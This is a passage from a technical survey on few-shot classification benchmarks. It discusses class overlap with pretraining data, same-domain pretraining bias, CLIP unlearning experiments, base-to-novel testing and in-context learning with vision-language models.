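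They compared each estimate with the accuracy on a large query set. For prototypical networks on *mini*-ImageNet, whose true average was 66.1%, the results were:

| Way of estimating | Average estimate | Typical error on one task |
|---|---|---|
| Set some images aside once | 63.7% | 16.6 points |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 64.0% | 9.0 points |
| Leave one image out at a time | 51.7% | 16.1 points |
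| Bootstrapping (random resampling) | 37.7% | 26.5 points |

Leaving out one image at a time keeps the most images for training, so its poor result is surprising. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that class imbalance is the cause. Removing one horse image leaves four horse images and five of every other class, and the image to classify always comes from the class with fewer images. MAML's estimated accuracy fell to 17%, below chance, when its true accuracy was 60%.

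An error of 9 points is not much worse than the best that 25 labels allow. Even with 25 new labelled images, estimating accuracy from the share of correct answers would give an average error of about 7.5 points. The benchmark average may be the better forecast. If accuracies vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 8 points, guessing the average every time gives a typical error of 6.4 points. That works only if the new task resembles the benchmark's episodes, and a user with five kinds of floor tile has no reason to assume it does. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that future methods combine the two sources of information.

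Such estimates can also be used to choose between methods for a particular task, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. On *mini*-ImageNet, choosing a method for each episode with the best of the four estimates gave 64.3% accuracy, while using prototypical networks every time gave 66.1%. On CIFAR-FS, the best estimate gave 73.4%, and the best single method gave 72.1%. In the journal version of the study, Shimabucoro, Chavhan and colleagues (2024) conclude that existing estimates are good enough for choosing a method, but still not for predicting its accuracy.

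## Are the held-out classes really new to the model?

Usually they are new in only one sense. A paper that calls a class unseen can mean any of three things:

- The model trained on no examples labelled with that class.
- The model trained on no data of that kind, as when a model that learned from photographs has to classify handwriting.
- The class appeared nowhere in the training data, labelled or not.

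A class that meets the third condition also meets the first, but the second is independent of both. For example, a newly discovered beetle is a new class even though photographs of it look much like photographs of other beetles. For a model trained on photographs of lions, a sketch of a lion is a new kind of image from a class it was trained on.

Dividing a dataset into base and novel classes guarantees only the first condition, and only if the model learned from nothing but the base classes. The choice between the two protocols doesn't affect whether a class is new to the model, because sampling episodes and fitting one large final layer both happen after the feature extractor has finished training.

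| Model and test classes | No labels for the class | New kind of data | Class absent from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on *mini*-ImageNet's base classes, tested on its novel classes | yes | no | probably |
| The same model, tested on Omniglot's characters | yes | yes | probably |
| Trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, tested on *mini*-ImageNet's novel classes | no | no | no |
| CLIP, tested on dog breeds | captions instead of labels | no | almost certainly not |

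("Probably" is the best we can say for the first row because a king crab could still turn up in the background of a beach photograph with some other label.)

### Test classes among the pretraining labels

Even the first condition can fail when a tester uses a ready-made extractor. Zero-shot researchers kept the training and test classes of each dataset apart, but they often took their image features from a network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Xian and colleagues found that six of the ten test classes in Animals with Attributes (AWA1), a dataset of 50 animal classes, were also ImageNet classes, including chimpanzees, leopards and pigs. The extractor had therefore trained on labelled photographs of those six classes. They regard this as a violation of the zero-shot condition because they count training the extractor as part of training the model.

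They noticed that every method scored higher on the overlapping classes than on the others. They then built new splits without any overlap and ran 13 methods on both versions. Averaged over the methods, the scores were:

| Dataset | Old test classes that overlap with ImageNet | Old split | New split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 (animals) | 6 of 10 | 69.8% | 53.3% |
| aPY (objects and animals) | 7 of 12 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
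| SUN (scenes) | 6 of 72 | 49.9% | 48.1% |
| CUB (birds) | 1 of 50 | 45.3% | 44.5% |

AWA1 fits the expected pattern, with a drop of more than 16 points. But aPY's average rose slightly, even though it had almost as large a share of overlapping classes. The new splits contain different test classes, which may be easier or harder than the old ones, and the new aPY split has fewer than half as many training images. So we can't attribute all of AWA1's drop to the overlap, although the higher scores on the overlapping classes suggest that it caused a good part of the drop.

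The overlap also affects comparisons between methods. On AWA1, SAE ranked first of 13 methods on the old split, with 80.6%, and ninth on the new one, with 53.0%.

The overlap between the classes used for pretraining and the held-out classes can change with the feature extractor. Another method, SYNC, had a published score of 62.8% on SUN. Its creators told Xian and colleagues that the features came from a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs that shares classes with SUN. With features from a network trained on ImageNet, SYNC scored 59.1%.

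When the pretraining labels are public, a tester can compare them with the held-out classes and remove any that overlap, or use a benchmark such as ImageNet-CoG, which is designed to avoid such overlap.

### New classes in familiar images

A model can pass that check and still know a great deal about the test images. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured how much a model gains from pretraining on the same kind of data as the test. They compared three conditions:

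1. No pretraining. The network trains only on the N × k support examples of each episode.
2. Pretraining on other classes of the same dataset, as in most few-shot benchmarks.
3. Pretraining on a different dataset that has no classes in common with the test.

They ran matching networks, prototypical networks and relation networks on eight datasets. *mini*-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS contain ordinary photographs, one dataset contains medical images, and the other five contain music notation, Omniglot's characters, and historical writing from Greek, Egyptian and East Asian sources. Where the dataset was large enough, the episodes had 5 or 20 classes and 1, 5 or 10 labelled examples per class.

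Pretraining on the same dataset added 33.41 percentage points to the accuracy without pretraining. Pretraining on other datasets added 23.75. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call the difference of 9.66 points an optimistic bias. Write $A$ for average accuracy. The bias is then

$$B = (A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{none}}) - (A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{none}}) = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{other}}$$

The score without pretraining cancels out when one gain is subtracted from the other. This helps because a network trained from scratch on five or ten images is a very weak baseline, which makes both gains look large.

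The bias varies a lot between datasets:

| Test dataset | Gain from same dataset | Gain from other datasets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mini*-ImageNet | 9.97 | 7.95 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-FS | 13.43 | 10.45 | 2.98 |
| Average of all eight | 33.41 | 23.75 | 9.66 |

If the average weights all eight datasets equally, the other six have a mean difference of about 12 points. On the five writing and music datasets, pretraining on the same dataset added 37 to 46 points.

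Pretraining of any kind added only 8 to 13 points on photographs, so changing the kind of data could not have lowered accuracy much. The kind of data can matter far more for better-trained networks. In Chen and colleagues' test on bird species, the plain baseline scored 83% after training on other birds and 66% after training on *mini*-ImageNet.

The absolute scores raise the same concern. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues shrank every image to 40 by 40 pixels, so that any dataset could serve as the source for any other, and pretrained for only 4,000 episodes. On Omniglot's 5-way 1-shot test, pretraining on other Omniglot characters gave 62.3%, while Vinyals and colleagues reported 98.1% for matching networks in 2016. In 20-way episodes of photographs, pretraining on other datasets was worse than no pretraining. The study is good evidence that class-disjoint splits leave a large advantage in place,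 but we can't correct other people's results by subtracting 9.66 points.

The average over "other datasets" also combines some very different sources. For Omniglot, these range from other collections of handwriting to medical images. In 5-way 1-shot episodes, they gave 43.4% on average, 19 points below pretraining on Omniglot itself. In 20-way 5-shot episodes, the average was 53.8%, but individual sources ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%, and Omniglot itself gave 61.7%. The best outside source therefore beat the familiar one by 11 points. (Size may be one reason. The Greek and East Asian collections have five and ten times as many images as Omniglot.)

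Fine-tuning on the support set gives some further evidence of what the network had already learned in pretraining. When the network was pretrained on a different dataset from the one used for testing, fine-tuning added 3.8 points with one labelled example per class and 10.2 with ten. When it was pretrained on the same dataset, fine-tuning lowered the score by half a point with one example and added only 3.2 points with ten. We would expect this if the network had already learned most of what it could learn from the support images about that kind of data.

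Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also found that pretraining on other datasets helped almost as much without labels as with them. They treated each image as its own class, put altered copies of it in the support set, and trained the network to match the original to its copies. With fine-tuning, this added 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 for pretraining with labels. If a network can learn nearly as much from unlabelled images, then withholding the labels of the test classes keeps little information from it. They didn't test this directly by pretraining on unlabelled images of the test classes.

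Whether "bias" is the right word depends on who will use the model. The maker of a bird-identification app may well have thousands of labelled photographs of common species and only five of a rare one, so pretraining on other birds is the right way to set up the test. A hospital with five scans of a new disease and no large labelled collection of similar scans should expect results closer to those from other datasets.

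### Is *mini*-ImageNet in-distribution?

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues describe *mini*-ImageNet's usual test as in-domain, and compare it to an ordinary test in which the training and test data come from the same distribution. Setlur and colleagues describe the same test as out-of-distribution. The two descriptions don't conflict on the facts, because they refer to distributions of different things.

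Galan-Cuenca and colleagues treat the image as the unit of sampling. *Mini*-ImageNet's base and novel classes are all made up of colour photographs with similar textures, backgrounds and lighting, so their image distributions are nearly the same.

For Setlur and colleagues, it is a task, meaning a particular set of classes to tell apart. They argue that no single distribution of tasks could plausibly have produced both the training and the test episodes. Suppose that one did, and that it drew five classes at a time from *mini*-ImageNet's 100. Each class would have a 5% chance of appearing in any episode. The probability that a given class is missing from 1,000 training episodes is

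$$0.95^{1000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-23}$$

yet all 20 novel classes are missing. Suppose instead that the pool is much larger, say 10,000 classes. Then 1,000 episodes would include about 3,900 different classes, but the training episodes of *mini*-ImageNet include only 64.

*mini*-ImageNet's creators divided its classes at random. Random division normally gives training and test data from the same distribution, but Setlur and colleagues argue that a random division of classes is not a random division of tasks. If we divided the sets of five classes at random instead, a test task would be a new combination of classes that had nearly all appeared in training.

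The two conventions agree about some tests and disagree about the most common one:

| Test of a model trained on *mini*-ImageNet's base classes | By task | By image |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the base classes | in-distribution | in-distribution |
| *mini*-ImageNet's novel classes | out-of-distribution | in-distribution |
| Omniglot's characters | out-of-distribution | out-of-distribution |

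Neither usage is new. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues classify tests by dataset, and Setlur and colleagues mention that Lee and colleagues had already done so in 2020.

Under either convention, a class can be unseen in training and still be in-distribution. In one version of their shoe experiment, Setlur and colleagues drew 1,000 training tasks at random, and 16 of the attribute pairs in the test tasks did not appear in any of them. The test tasks with those pairs are still in-distribution, because the same random process produced them and could have put them in the training set.

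Setlur and colleagues point out that much of the theory behind episodic training assumes that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, an assumption that *mini*-ImageNet doesn't meet. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues think the benchmark is too easy to represent the situation of people who have no data similar to their new classes, and both criticisms can be right. A paper could avoid confusion by describing its test as "new classes, same kind of image".

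### Classes that CLIP already knows

Nobody outside OpenAI can check directly whether the held-out classes appeared in CLIP's pretraining data, because the company hasn't published it. CLIP was also trained on captions instead of a fixed set of labels, so there is no list of training classes to compare with the held-out ones. Any dog breed or car model in a popular benchmark has almost certainly appeared in some of those captions.

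The test photographs may also be in the pretraining data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that models score higher in zero-shot classification on test images that also appear, exactly or nearly, in their pretraining data. Removing the duplicates would solve that problem but leave all the other photographs of the same breed. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of ways in which benchmark material reaches a model, makes the related point that, for tests in general, searches for duplicates can't find cases where each test item is new but its pattern is very common in the training data.

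Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tried to make familiar classes new again by removing them from CLIP. Retraining it without those classes was out of the question, so they used unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove specific knowledge. (They call the usual test "partially transductive" because CLIP has already met the classes. This is unrelated to the transductive methods described earlier.)

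Their unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, needs a set of images to forget and a set to retain. For each weight $\theta_i$ in the network, it measures how strongly the classification loss on each set depends on that weight, using the average squared gradient. Call the two results $F_i$ for the forget set and $R_i$ for the retain set. If $F_i > \alpha R_i$, the method changes the weight to

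$$\theta_i \times \min\left(\frac{\lambda R_i}{F_i},\ 1\right)$$

and otherwise leaves it alone. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ control how selective and how strong the change is. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, for example, a weight that matters 20 times as much for dogs as for the retained images would shrink to a twentieth of its size.

Kravets and colleagues ran the unlearning separately on seven datasets, including dogs, cars, flowers, aircraft and birds. When CLIP was given only the class names, its average accuracy on the target classes fell from 62.3% to 3.5%. On five datasets not used in the unlearning, its accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on average. They then tested 14 few-shot methods with 1 to 16 labelled images of each class.

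CoOp, a well-known method that learns the wording around the class names in CLIP's text input, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%, averaged over the datasets and numbers of images. The other existing methods fell by similar amounts. The exception was SEPRES, which Kravets and colleagues introduced in the same paper:

| Labelled images per class | CoOp, original CLIP | CoOp, after unlearning | SEPRES, original CLIP | SEPRES, after unlearning |
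|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 8.1% | 68.5% | 32.7% |
| 4 | 71.7% | 15.7% | 75.3% | 58.2% |
| 16 | 78.5% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 76.9% |

The paper doesn't make clear whether its average drop of "55%" is in percentage points or relative to the original score, but it must be in points. The 13 existing methods fall from an average of 70.6% to 12.7%, which is a drop of 57.9 points, or 82% of the original score. Including SEPRES brings the average drop to 55.2 points, so the published figure seems to cover all 14 methods, although the paper attributes it to the 13 existing ones.

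### Did unlearning damage the model?

One objection to this experiment is that a model that has unlearned dogs may differ from one that was never trained on them. Unlearning shrinks the weights that mattered most for dogs, and a model could need those same weights to learn about dogs again. Few-shot scores would then be too low, because they would reflect damage from unlearning rather than how well the model learns a new class.

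The SEPRES results count against a strong version of this objection. With 16 images per class, SEPRES comes within about five points of its original score, so a small amount of data is enough for a method to largely make up for whatever unlearning did to the network. SEPRES adjusts CLIP internally and adds a trainable correction to the vector that represents each class, whereas CoOp still relies on the class names, which no longer match the right images after unlearning. Much of CoOp's collapse may therefore come from its dependence on names rather than from poor image features. A linear probe would have been a useful comparison because it ignores the names, but it isn't among the 14 methods.

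Kravets and colleagues also tested the objection directly. They trained small versions of CLIP from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out all the dogs, all the birds or all the vehicles. They trained another on everything and then made it unlearn the same classes. If unlearning is a fair substitute for never having met a class, few-shot methods should score about the same on both:

| Few-shot accuracy on the removed classes | Never trained on them | Trained, then unlearned |
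|---|---|---|
| Average of the 13 existing methods | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| CoOp | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| SEPRES | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| SEPRES, birds only, 16 images per class | 28.6% | 56.4% |

Kravets and colleagues conclude that the two are similar. The averages for the existing methods do match closely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The models that never trained on the classes could already get 6% to 8% right from the names alone, so the labelled images added almost nothing. Nearly every method scores close to the minimum in both conditions, so the scores would agree whether or not the models were alike.

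Only SEPRES scores well above the minimum, and it does considerably better after unlearning than in the other condition. On birds with 16 images per class, the difference is 28 points. This is the opposite of what the objection predicts. Unlearning seems to leave something behind that makes the classes easier to relearn.

If the same is true of the full-sized CLIP, then SEPRES's 76.9% overstates how well it would do on classes that were not in CLIP's training data. The check gives no sign that unlearning made the existing methods' scores unfairly low. But the small models trained on a tiny fraction as much data as CLIP and were right only about half the time on their other classes, so we can't infer from them how well a full-sized CLIP trained without dogs would do when given its first 16 photographs of each breed.

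## How are the protocols applied to models that learn from a prompt or from class names?

Some models can classify new classes without a newly fitted final layer. A vision-language model such as CLIP can build the layer from the class names, and a large language model can label a query using labelled examples in its prompt. N-way k-shot tests work for both kinds of model with mostly the same procedure. But the score can mean something different, because the model may be able to answer from the class names alone, without using the examples.

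### Class names in place of weights

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training gives a photograph and its caption similar vectors. To classify images, the tester puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a lion" and runs the phrase through the text encoder to get a vector $t_j$. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured-Condensed Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models for Fine-grained Image Recognition*, write the probability of class $j$ as

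$$p_j = \frac{\exp(\cos(f(x), t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(f(x), t_i)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that CLIP learned in training. (This is a different Liu from the one behind RepICL.) The formula is the cosine layer described earlier, with text vectors as its weights. Adding a class takes no more than typing its name.

Ferragu and colleagues tested CLIP in episodes with this layer, with a nearest-centroid rule that uses only the support images, and with the average of the two sets of probabilities:

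| Test | Names only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mini*-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 99.4% | 75.1% | 97.6% |
| *mini*-ImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 99.4% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| Omniglot, episodes of varying size | 6.5% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| Fungi, episodes of varying size | 23.2% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

The names-only classifier ignores the support set, so its score is the same with one example as with five. Its 99.4% is nominally a 5-way 1-shot result, but CLIP used no examples, and adding one photograph per class lowered accuracy slightly. On Omniglot, where a class has a name like "Tagalog character 1", the names are almost useless and the accuracy comes from the examples.

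### Tuning on half the classes

Researchers usually test CLIP-like models on unseen classes with *base-to-novel testing* rather than with episodes. They divide a dataset's classes into base and novel groups, normally halves, and tune the model on a few labelled images of each base class. They then score it on both groups, supplying only the class names for the novel group. The tuning can be very light. CoOp, for instance, learns only the wording around the class name, and that wording works with any class name.

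If $B$ and $N$ here stand for the accuracy on the base and novel classes, the headline score is their harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{2BN}{B + N}$$

With 82% on the base classes and 64% on the novel ones, $H$ is 71.9%, slightly below the ordinary average of 73%. The harmonic mean falls further below the average as the gap between the two scores widens. Scores of 100% and 46% also average 73%, but their harmonic mean is 63%.

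Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on 14 datasets of similar-looking classes, such as dog breeds, car models and dishes, with 16 labelled images per base class. Their own method, SCPT, adds information about how the class names relate to one another. TCP is an earlier tuning method:

| Method | Base classes | Novel classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no tuning | 60.1% | 63.9% | 61.9% |
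| CoOp | 76.3% | 55.1% | 64.0% |
| TCP | 77.6% | 64.5% | 70.5% |
| SCPT | 78.7% | 64.9% | 71.2% |

CoOp has a better harmonic mean than untuned CLIP even though tuning cost it almost 9 points on the novel classes. SCPT's harmonic mean is 9 points above CLIP's, but its novel-class accuracy is only one point higher. If that accuracy hadn't moved at all, the harmonic mean would still have reached 70.5%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from classes for which the method had labels, so anyone interested in unseen classes should look at the novel column. (On Food500, a collection of 500 dishes, SCPT scores 49.5% on the novel classes and untuned CLIP 52.0%.)

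Base-to-novel testing also doesn't measure confusion between the two halves, because each half has its own list of possible answers. A model that made no mistakes within either half but always ranked the base names above the novel ones would score 100% on both halves, but 0% on the novel images once the lists were merged. Merging lowers accuracy even for untuned CLIP, which scores 60.1% and 63.9% on the separate halves but 55.8% when all the classes are possible answers. Tuned models could lose more, since tuning may favour the base names.

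The test doesn't measure learning from examples of new classes either, because the model gets no images of them. "16-shot" describes the base classes. Dimitrovski and colleagues go further, tuning on one collection of aerial photographs and testing on another. But such collections often share classes, like forests and airports, so this partly tests generalisation to new images rather than new classes.

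### The argument against episodes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues prefer base-to-novel testing, together with few-shot tests on all classes at once, to episodes. They argue that real applications often involve hundreds of categories instead of five or ten, and that small subsets of classes can't reveal confusion across the whole list. They also object that episodes assume plenty of queries, and that each episode has a closed list of answers, so it is a poor test of a model that should handle any name.

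The first two objections are sound, because accuracy depends on N. The third is weak, because scoring on a full test set takes at least as many labelled images as running episodes drawn from it.

The fourth also applies to base-to-novel testing, since the model must still match every novel image to one of the listed names. Only a test that supplies examples can show how a model handles five photographs of a class whose name gives it no useful information.

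### An episode written as a prompt

In *in-context learning*, the labelled examples go into the model's input and its weights stay fixed. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) builds each episode as one long prompt. Each support image follows the word "image", and its class label follows the word "label". The query image comes last, without a label, and the model's next word is its answer.

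When a model learns from a prompt, the sampling and scoring stay the same as in any other episode, and starting a new prompt takes the place of discarding the classifier. But the output layer covers the model's whole vocabulary, so the model can give an answer outside the N classes, and its accuracy can fall below $1/N$.

Prompts also get long, even with one query each. A 5-way 5-shot prompt contains 26 images, and a 20-way 5-shot prompt contains 101. A prompt for the standard *mini*-ImageNet test, with 500 training images for each of 20 classes, would contain 10,001 images, or several million tokens at a few hundred tokens per image.

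de Senneville and colleagues ran 3-way episodes from ten image datasets on Ministral 3 (3B), a small open model. It scored 34.4% with one example per class, about the same as guessing, then 77.2% with two and 85.4% with five. One possible reason for the jump is that in a 1-shot prompt no label appears twice, so nothing in the prompt shows that images of the same kind share a label.

The features were better than the answers. With three examples per class, the model answered 82.4% of queries correctly, while a nearest-centroid rule on a small set of directions in its internal features reached about 90%. (The rule had some help, since de Senneville and colleagues had used episodes from the same ten datasets to find those directions.)

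### Meaningless labels

Ordinary few-shot classifiers never receive the word "lion", only a class number. A language model given the real name can ignore the examples and rely on what it already knows about lions. Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, measured how much this matters in 5-way 1-shot episodes. They used six standard datasets and six unusual ones, including Lego bricks, yoga poses and Egyptian hieroglyphs, with 1,000 fixed episodes for each. These are the averages for two open models that accept images and text:

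| What the model gets | Qwen3-VL, standard | Qwen3-VL, unusual | Qwen2.5-VL, standard | Qwen2.5-VL, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names, no examples | 95.1% | 57.0% | 92.2% | 47.9% |
| Class names and examples | 84.9% | 76.9% | 76.0% | 64.5% |
| Examples labelled "Class 1" to "Class 5" | 28.9% | 26.6% | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| The same examples, one at a time | 88.9% | 68.9% | 92.8% | 74.0% |

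In the first three rows, both models score highest on the standard datasets when given no examples. Replacing the class names with numbers lowers Qwen3-VL's score from 84.9% to 28.9%, not far above the 20% chance level. Most of its score with names must therefore have come from recognising the classes rather than learning them from the prompt.

Examples help on the novel datasets partly because Wang and colleagues classed a dataset as novel if models did poorly on it from class names alone and clearly improved with an example.

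The last row shows that the models can compare the images. The model does the same-or-different test on the query and each support image in a separate prompt, and the class with the strongest "yes" is the prediction. Qwen3-VL's 28.9% therefore reflects a failure to use five labelled images in one prompt, not the quality of its visual features. One example per class may also be especially hard, given how much Ministral gained from a second.

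Fine-tuning on episodes also helps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on 1,000 episodes from *mini*-ImageNet's base classes, all with real class names. Its score with numbered labels on the standard datasets rose from 28.9% to 56.3%.

Even nonsense words need checking. Researchers often use "Foo" and "Bar", which programmers have paired for decades. de Senneville and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Ministral one example with one of these labels, and it assigned a 48.9% probability to the other word as the next label, before that word had appeared in the prompt. With "Rud" and "Baz" the figure was zero, and accuracy was higher. (Another approach is to keep the names and remove the knowledge behind them, as Kravets and colleagues did with unlearning.)

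Some tests of these models use class names and no examples. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a test with four answer options, where the three wrong ones are either random or classes that another classifier often confuses with the right one. This is like choosing between episodes with uniformly sampled classes and episodes with similar classes. The paper's other test lets the model name the object freely, then matches its answer to the closest class name, which is closer to a test on all classes.

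### Flipped labels

Swapping the labels is a harsher way to separate learning from recall. For example, positive film reviews in the prompt are labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". A model that relies on prior knowledge will give the wrong answers under the swapped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes this from randomising the labels, where the examples are noise and the tester still counts the true label as correct.

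Results conflict on whether small language models can learn swapped labels from a prompt. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed the swapped labels on 51.6% of reviews in one sentiment dataset and 52.6% in another, which is about chance. The paper also reports that the models never "overrode" their prior knowledge, but no model could have done so by its measure, which requires a prediction to match both the true label and its opposite. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, all the models, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned swapped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech and improved with more examples.

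The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt swapped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. A test at a single small k could therefore miss learning that requires more examples. These experiments use familiar classes, so they test whether a model can learn a new labelling rule rather than recognise a new class.

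### The order of the examples

The order of the support examples in a prompt can affect the result, which adds a source of variation that ordinary episodes don't have. A nearest-centroid classifier, for example, gives the same result in any order. *Order Matters* (2025) compared the effects of reordering the same examples and choosing different ones. On classification tasks, choosing different examples changed scores only 9% more on average than reordering them did. On a set of news articles, scores had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points in each case.

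Averages can hide the effect of example order. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering twelve examples left the average preference for the right label unchanged, but in half of the prompts it changed the odds by a factor of more than 2.7. The parts of the network that look up labels favour recent examples, and other parts counteract this bias. With 24 of those other parts disabled, the model preferred whichever label came last. Testers should therefore reshuffle the examples in each episode, so that no class always comes last, and use the same orders for every model they compare.

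### Models trained to learn from examples

Language models learn in-context learning as a by-product of their training. Other models are trained for it directly, on episodes, and take feature vectors from a frozen extractor as input instead of words. The class labels in these episodes are arbitrary codes, so the models can't use information from class names.

RepICL, by Liu and colleagues, first rescales each episode's features so that the support examples have the same spread in every direction in which they vary. A network then processes the support examples and the query together, and RepICL assigns the query to the class whose average output is most similar to the query's. The tests use datasets, feature extractors and kinds of data that were absent from its training, so "unseen" covers these as well as new classes.

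Logistic regression, fitted separately in each episode, beat every earlier in-context learner in all 12 of the benchmark's settings. RepICL's inductive version beat logistic regression in all 12, but only by 0.3 to 1.3 points. The gain came from the 36% of queries that were at least as close to a wrong class's centroid as to their own. RepICL got 27.6% of these right and logistic regression 24.7%, while logistic regression did slightly better on the remaining queries. All episodes were 5-way 5-shot, so the results don't show whether the advantage would hold with more classes.

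*Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* presents TAIL, a model that has a large dictionary of label codes and picks some at random for each episode. Every code so gets some training, even if no training episode has more than five classes, and the model can then use a hundred codes at once. It can also work on kinds of data it wasn't trained on. After training only on images, it scored 40.6% on 5-way 1-shot episodes of music genres, compared with 39.1% for the nearest-centroid rule.

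TAIL's ranking depends on the benchmark. In its own paper, it beats a linear probe on most image datasets, for example scoring 89.4% against 80.3% on 1-shot episodes of aircraft models. In Liu and colleagues' reproduction, which used a much wider range of extractors, it scored 3 to 9 points below logistic regression in every setting.

Which method performs best also depends on N. With one example per class, the version of TAIL trained on up to five classes led until the test reached about 70 classes, where both the linear probe and the nearest-centroid rule overtook it. A version trained on up to 50 classes stayed ahead through 100 classes.
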